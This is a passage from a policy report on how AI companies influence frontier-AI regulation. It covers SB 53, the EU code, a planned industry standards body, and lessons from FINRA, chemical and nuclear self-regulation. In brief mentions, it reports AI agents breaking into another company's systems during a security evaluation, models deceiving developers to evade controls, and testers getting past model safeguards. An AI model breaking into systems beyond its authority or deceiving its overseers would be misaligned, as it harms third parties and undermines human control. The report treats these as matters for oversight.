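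This approach came partly from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had promoted it, and governments wanted something similar. Seven developers had agreed in July 2023 to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included outside testing before release. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November.

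At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Each could choose its own thresholds, and the pledge set no penalty for breaking them. METR later counted 12 companies that had published such a framework.

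### What California and the EU added

California first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, won several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security.

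Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what the company and other leading developers already did.

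| | Seoul pledge (2024) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code, safety chapter (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The state, through a ban on unreasonable risk | The company | The company |
| Outside checks | As the company sees fit | Yearly audit | The company describes any it uses | Testing, with exemptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | None | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days |
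| Largest penalty | None | 10% of the computing cost of training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

SB 53 mainly adds a legal duty to keep promises that used to be voluntary. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, says in its framework that it will not release a model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If its new model completes 60%, releasing it would break the law. But the law does not penalise lax frameworks, so Halden may raise its threshold to 70% as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

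Companies change their own safety standards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The EU code leaves companies less freedom. It names four risks that every signatory must assess and requires outside testing of many leading models, but it still lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

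It is harder to say how much of this counts as influence. SB 53 closely matches what companies were already doing, but legislators may have copied the companies' frameworks because they were the only working examples. The removal of an audit requirement is stronger evidence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in the bill's final weeks. Developers had long opposed compulsory audits, and Newsom had already vetoed a bill that contained them. The legislature may have been responding to the companies, to Newsom, or to the companies' influence on Newsom.

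In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in at another company.

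California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and not disclosing all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and the claims Johnson describes concern missing safeguards and withheld information, not a breach of the framework. If they are true, the state did not get the information it needed from either the framework or the reporting duty.

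### A rulebook the public cannot read

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a blueprint for a federal law on the most capable models. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared in the same week as Trump's executive order on frontier models, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders.

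The administration preferred to negotiate with companies directly. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials and developers were discussing benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models, and who should get access to them. The talks built on a June order that already had a much shorter review period than an earlier draft.

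On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a voluntary framework at the White House, which does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) describes its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, based on accounts from people familiar with the talks. Developers may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said it does not clearly define either condition. The framework appears to leave out open models.

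Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes new regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Because the text is secret, outside researchers also can't look for industry influence in the usual way, by comparing the text with what each company asked for.

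### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a great deal of computing power. By 20 July, the US administration was considering a similar watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three days later, three policy specialists argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices officials were already making.

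The plan for a body with federal oversight then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order to create one, but the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump personally against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

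OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set it up by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, had not been set up as of early December.

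The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. The group was considering several well-known people to lead or advise it, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, but had not yet approached all of them.

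The three companies would in effect be writing standards that could later apply to their competitors. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, but they could come under the standards once their models became capable enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it had a commercial reason to object, as Indian Head did when steel companies packed the vote on plastic conduit.

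Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They promised internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta and Nvidia signed it after opposing a body that might have enforced such promises, but they may also have opposed that body because they did not want three competitors to write the standards.

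Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven failure," according to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). Other industries have regulated themselves for longer, with mixed results.

### FINRA and the agency above it

The law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so FINRA does not fit the usual idea of self-regulation. It writes rules for its members, inspects and fines them, and can put them out of business by expelling them. The SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval after public comment, and the SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can discipline FINRA itself.

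A scandal in the 1990s shows why the supervision matters. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, investors pay a gap of at least 25 cents between the buying and selling price. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the market and regulated the dealers, but had done little about the practice, which profited its members. In 1996, the SEC censured the association, which had to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and give outsiders at least half of the seats on its board.

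Supervision did not prevent every failure. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his firm belonged to FINRA. The price-quoting case is more relevant to AI, because the misconduct benefited many members at once and they had no reason to report each other.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme had much weaker enforcement. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies feared strict new laws. Their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required every member to accept its principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. Nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

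In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996. Because larger plants normally pollute more, they compared each plant's toxic emissions with the amount predicted from its size, its industry and the year. Members of the program improved no faster than other companies, and on some measures more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation.

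A simple calculation explains how this could happen. Suppose Halden can save $40 million a year by skipping tests that an industry standard requires.

| | Chance of discovery | Cost to Halden if discovered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 10% | $50 million in bad publicity | $5 million |
| Regular inspection | 90% | $50 million in bad publicity | $45 million |
| Expulsion that drives away customers | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |

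If Halden is bound only by a promise, it saves money by cheating. Either regular inspections or a serious penalty would change that. Responsible Care had neither in the years King and Lenox studied.

The programme did better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that joining it cut the accident rate at members' plants by more than two-thirds. Plants pay for much of the damage from their own explosions, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution, so members had more reason to follow the safety code even if nobody checked. In 2005, the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems, a change the earlier research could not assess.

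### The nuclear operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country is a member. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO's president then announces the grades to all the chief executives at a private meeting.

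The usual measure of success is how often a reactor shuts down automatically because something has gone wrong. This happened about seven times a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 and about once a year by the mid-1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. INPO and the NRC both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost completely through the reactor's lid.

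The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

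Peer pressure still needed government backing. INPO spent years warning Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board so hard that the top executives left the following year. Rees considers the NRC's power to close a plant essential to INPO's influence.

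INPO achieved this while keeping its inspection reports and grades confidential, on the theory that engineers admit mistakes more readily in private. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the reports it receives from INPO. A standards body for AI might make the same argument for confidentiality, but the public would then have to trust that a regulator was reading the reports and could act on them.

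### How the AI plan compares

| | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government backstop | SEC supervises it | None for the codes | NRC can close a plant | None |
| Inspection | Yes | None by outsiders | Yes | Accredited auditors; own testing undecided |
| Expulsion | Ends a broker's business | Not used | Would endanger a plant's insurance | Not set out |
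| Shared cost of failures | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokers | Mostly reputation | Yes | None planned |

Three programmes are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, and FINRA and INPO differ from Responsible Care in several of them at once. Causation may also run the other way, if an industry that fears a strict regulator is more willing to build a strong self-regulator.

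The Standards Authority currently looks most like Responsible Care, though its accredited auditors would provide inspection that the chemical programme lacked. Shared liability would be the biggest change. An accident at one AI company damages the reputation of all of them, but each pays its own legal bills. If ten developers had to split the cost of a $10 billion accident equally, each would owe $1 billion, and so would have a strong reason to find out whether Halden was skipping its tests.

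Competition makes the nuclear industry's approach difficult for AI companies to copy. When the utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and lost little by showing their problems to engineers from another company. AI developers compete for the same customers and employees, and sharing the details of a dangerous capability may also reveal how a company trained its model.

Expelling a company without government supervision also carries legal risk. Antitrust law limits how competitors may act together to exclude another company, and ASME lost the Hydrolevel case under that law. FINRA has largely escaped such claims because the SEC supervises it. Even so, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that barred Cohere from its certificates could face a lawsuit without a government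 agency having endorsed its reasons.

Government backing could still come. The White House is considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have a civilian agency oversee frontier models, but Trump opposes federal legislation and, as Duball reports, Congress is at an impasse.

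## Does industry influence make rules worse, and which safeguards help?

Companies can change a rule without making it worse. In the earlier example, Halden's accident logs probably led to a better reporting deadline. Rules can also get worse without company influence, as when a new government drops a safeguard it never liked. Showing that a company's influence harmed the public therefore requires different evidence from showing that the company influenced the rule.

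Showing that industry influence made regulation worse takes evidence that the regulation is bad and evidence that industry caused the problem, but people often have only one of the two. Carpenter and Moss recall that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a columnist called the agency supervising offshore drilling a "striking example of regulatory capture". The spill was good evidence that regulation had failed but much weaker evidence that the oil industry had caused the failure, because an agency with too few engineers could have missed the same danger. Haeder and Yackee could link industry lobbying to changes in rules but could not show whether the changes were bad. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call the weak evidence on capture an open secret among scholars.

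Judging whether a rule has been made worse also requires something to compare it with. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the purpose of the statute behind the rule. This works fairly well for the EU's code of practice, because the AI Act came first. It doesn't work for American policy on frontier models, since Congress has passed no statute on them. It also can't detect harm in the statute itself, where Stigler thought industries exerted much of their influence.

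### A test for a single change

Three questions help to judge a change to a rule, whoever asked for it:

1. Does it correct an error, give the same protection at lower cost, or lower the protection?
2. Could someone outside the industry check the reason for it?
3. Do rivals or other groups with opposed interests agree with it?

Agreement between companies is reassuring only if they want different things, as the refiners who all gained from oil import quotas did not.

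Companies often argue that a requirement is unworkable, a claim that is hard to check in advance but easy to check later. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Google first said it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A regulator could record such predictions and trust each company more or less according to how accurate its earlier ones were.

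One change to the code of practice that passes is the exemption from outside testing for models no more dangerous than those already on sale. Developers argued that there were too few qualified testers, which anyone can check by asking testing organisations how many models they could take on. If testers are scarce, using them only for models that pose new dangers costs less and gives up little protection.

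The two sides also came fairly close on outside testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, suggested recommending, but not requiring, outside assessment for models that pose more risk than existing ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, thought the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards, but it welcomed the changes that made it harder for developers to exclude themselves from outside testing. Exempting a model because it poses no more risk than an older one keeps protection equal only if someone has tested the older model properly.

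Moving large-scale discrimination to the list of optional risks lowered protection, because a developer could now decide that the risk did not apply to its model. The chairs' reason was that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Outsiders could check that reason, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, did. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that the EU AI Act itself refers to international approaches that count bias and discrimination among the risks of such models.

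The chairs' decision on manipulation also suggests that the law left them some choice. They kept harmful manipulation on the main list despite a request in the industry paper to make it optional too. The paper gave similar reasons, that harmful manipulation depends mostly on how people use a model and that another part of the Act already deals with it.

Groups with opposed interests did not agree to the change on discrimination either. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, signed a letter of protest. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the time, and Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker text. If he was right, the change may have harmed the public even if the companies that asked for it had little influence on it.

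Other requests are harder to judge. Under the third draft, developers would have had to file risk forecasts and plans four weeks after first notifying the AI Office of a model. The industry paper objected that training would usually still be under way, so the filing would be misleading. Outsiders can confirm the timing, but only developers know how often their early forecasts are wrong. Officials might also want a rough forecast while the developer can still change its plans. Before deciding, they could ask developers for past forecasts alongside the final test results.

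The test also misses harm that builds up over several changes. Suppose a rule would stop 90 of every 100 dangerous releases, and the drafters accept ten changes that each let two more through. Each change looks trivial, but the final rule stops only 70. Drafters therefore need to compare the final text with the first draft as well as with the previous one. A rule's effect also depends on how companies comply, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that both the code and the European standards leave them considerable discretion.

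### When large developers ask for stricter rules

Most of the lobbying described so far aimed at lighter rules. Anthropic has instead asked the US government to require safety tests and tighten controls on chip exports, and it endorsed California's SB 53. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

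Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal. The investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", though he said that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks had made his career investing in startups.

Sacks has since described the motive in different ways. In March 2026 he objected to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. But he said Anthropic might be acting for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. By August he was again talking about regulatory capture, Fortune (2026) reported.

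People can support the same rule for moral and commercial reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans sent them customers. A single company can have both motives if its researchers fear an accident and its sales staff notice that a new rule would hurt a rival.

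The design of the rule gives some evidence. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| Growing rival | $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| Startup | $50 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |

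A company that wanted to keep startups out would prefer a rule that covers everyone. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic's support for it is evidence against that motive. But the threshold does not help the growing rival, which spends about 17 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as Halden does. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting export controls, they also hold back its Chinese competitors.

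Much of the other evidence, such as Anthropic's remark that SB 53 would formalise its existing practices, fits either explanation. A company would want the law to require its own practices if it sincerely believed in them, or if it wanted competitors to bear the costs it had already paid.

Cases where the two motives lead to different behaviour would give better evidence. A company worried mainly about accidents should support a rule that costs it more than its rivals, and keep supporting it after falling behind them. It should also ask for the same things in private as in public. Researchers can check this by comparing published letters with any lobbying papers that leak or that courts obtain, which is how the tobacco industry's private views became public. For listed companies, Libgober's share-price method would show whether investors expected a law to help large developers and hurt small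 ones.

Knowing why a company wanted a rule would not show whether the rule was good. Boiler manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single national code, and the code made boilers safer. But a company with sincere fears can propose a licensing system that stops useful competition and prevents no accidents. Motive matters most when a company supports its request with test results that nobody else has seen, because officials then have to decide how far to trust the company.

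### Rules on the balance of committees

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits many of the private bodies that write standards in the United States, requires that no single interest dominate a committee. By its traditional measure, no category, such as producers or users, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards, or a majority on any other. Under that limit, producers can't pass a safety standard alone. Federal advisory committees work under a looser rule. A 1972 law requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" in the views represented, but each agency judges the balance of its own committees, and courts have disagreed about whether they can review that judgment.

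The effect of such limits depends on how the rules classify people. If all 54 company employees on Corporate Europe Observatory's list of 143 JTC 21 members counted as producers, a one-third limit would move seven seats to other groups. If the 24 consultants also counted as industry, it would move 31. Sorting members into categories also does not limit how many people one company sends. Euronews reported that at least three of the committee's members worked for Google and two for Amazon, and a few companies had more. A limit per employer would be easier to enforce than a limit per category if members had to name their employers.

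There is little direct evidence that balance rules improve standards. The contrast between the mixed boiler committee and the industry-dominated cigarette committee suggests they may. But a balanced panel offers no protection if another group can overrule it, as the packed vote on plastic conduit showed.

Balance also takes time, because someone has to recruit members from outside the industry and those members have to learn the process. If the rule leaves seats empty in the meantime, the committee loses expertise without becoming more balanced in practice.

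### Publishing members and meetings

Publishing delegates' employers and agencies' meetings lets other people notice when delegates from several countries work for the same company, or when an agency has met only one side. The best evidence that publication helps is the research it has made possible. Libgober could measure the value of meetings, and Krawiec could count contacts on the Volcker Rule, only because financial agencies published their logs.

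The same logs show the limits of disclosure. Agency staff knew that the public would see records of the Volcker Rule meetings, but financial firms still accounted for nearly all the contacts. Publishing the logs helps only if someone with the power to respond reads them, and it does not bring new participants into the meetings.

According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the European Commission cited personal data protection and copyright as reasons not to publish the minutes of JTC 21. It later relied on the standards bodies' commercial interests. Publishing the number of experts each company employs, without names or minutes, would avoid most of these problems. The Commission also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have included small firms and civil society, and publishing those reports would cost almost nothing.

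California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI, and they published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains how the more than 60 responses changed the text. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the responses. The report does not attribute comments to particular organisations, so readers can see why the text changed but can't trace a change to a company.

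More openness could make companies less frank, which is why Coglianese and colleagues accept some secrecy and American nuclear operators keep their reports private. Publishing who took part, and when, carries less of that risk than publishing what they said, though it may still lead people to hold the most useful conversations by phone.

### Keeping interested parties out

The strictest rule of this kind is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 recommend that officials meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and hold those meetings in public where possible. Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that countries had applied these recommendations patchily. The rule's effect is hard to isolate because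 a government willing to keep tobacco companies at a distance probably also wants strict tobacco laws.

The approach suits tobacco because health officials want people to stop using the product and need little help from its makers. AI regulators mostly want people to use the products safely, which requires much more knowledge of how they work. That is also why the European Commission refused to apply to JTC 21 the conflict-of-interest rules it has for its expert groups.

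Research on drug approval suggests that excluding only some people with industry ties could be enough. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees. Excluding members with financial conflicts would usually have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. In 2014, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by almost 1,400 members and found that those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it, but those who also had ties to its competitors were not.

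This suggests excluding people from decisions about their own employer's product rather than from the whole committee. Under such a rule, Dow's toxicologist could have stayed on the committee that set workplace exposure limits and joined its debates, but would not have been responsible for Dow's chemicals. Similarly, a standards committee could stop someone who edited a company-backed international standard from editing its European replacement.

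Excluding more people with conflicts of interest can make committees harder to fill. In 2007 Congress limited how often the FDA could let people with conflicts sit on its committees. Officials complained that they had trouble filling seats, and Congress removed the limits in 2012. The problem could be worse in AI, where many academics depend on companies for money or access to models.

Conflicts of interest also arise when governments hire advisers. Four civil society organisations complained about how the European Commission appointed its special envoy for industrial AI, alleging a conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The Commission has conflict-of-interest rules for such advisers, so the complaint is about whether it followed them.

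### Paying for legal and technical help

Wealthy commenters on financial rules seem to get much of their advantage from better legal and technical work, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest helping poorer groups pay for such work. They expect limits on campaign donations to make little difference at the comment stage. Their advice on legal help assumes that expertise causes commenters' success, which they could not prove.

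A 1975 law let the US Federal Trade Commission pay groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemaking. Businesses complained that the agency was funding its own supporters, and Congress scaled back the programme in 1980. California's utility regulator still pays consumer groups for their work on its cases, and customers cover the cost through their bills. A group gets paid only if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, which discourages padding. But it has to pay its lawyers and experts before it is reimbursed, and the regulator decides whether the contribution was substantial.

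Funding does not give groups access to every stage. When the US Federal Reserve wrote its rule on debit card fees, it met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo but with no small bank, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Smaller banks wanted card networks to set separate rates for them, but the Federal Reserve did not require this. A better comment might not have made up for the missing meetings. The groups that the EU pays to follow standards work are similarly limited, since they can join the debate but cannot vote.

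An agency could test cheaply whether such help works. If more groups applied than it could afford to support, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how often applicants with and without help got the changes they wanted. Since capable groups are more likely to apply, comparing applicants only with each other would keep that difference from being mistaken for an effect of the help.

AI standards work is short of expertise in human rights law as well as engineering. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) doubted that the standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights. Paying more campaigners to attend standards meetings would help with the expertise, but it would not satisfy people who object to private bodies making such decisions at all.

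### Governments that test models themselves

The other safeguards mostly change who speaks to officials, whereas the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) give officials their own evidence. In late 2024, the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing its cooperation, because anyone can download them. In December 2025, the UK institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time this took had risen from minutes to hours for one type of safeguard.

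Findings like these let a government check a company's claim that its safeguards work, or that testing is too immature for binding rules. They don't show that testing has yet made any rule stricter. The European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act is still the clearest example of government expertise changing a result. The Commission says having its staff at the committee's meetings also exposes problems early. When it relied on outside consultants, it often rejected finished standards or sent them back for more work. The early reviews take staff time, and the standards have still been late.

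Government testers still depend on companies. In Britain and the United States, developers of closed models give access voluntarily, so a tester that publishes harsh findings risks losing it. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access under the AI Act. But Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that EU policy gives technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules meant to govern them and leaves governments dependent on private infrastructure, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*.

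Testing is also expensive. The British government initially committed £100 million, and its institute competes for staff with companies that pay far more. People who move from a developer to an institute and back bring useful knowledge, but they may also bring the sympathies that Kwak described in financial regulators. Even a well-funded tester can't find out some facts, such as how many harmless requests a filter blocks.
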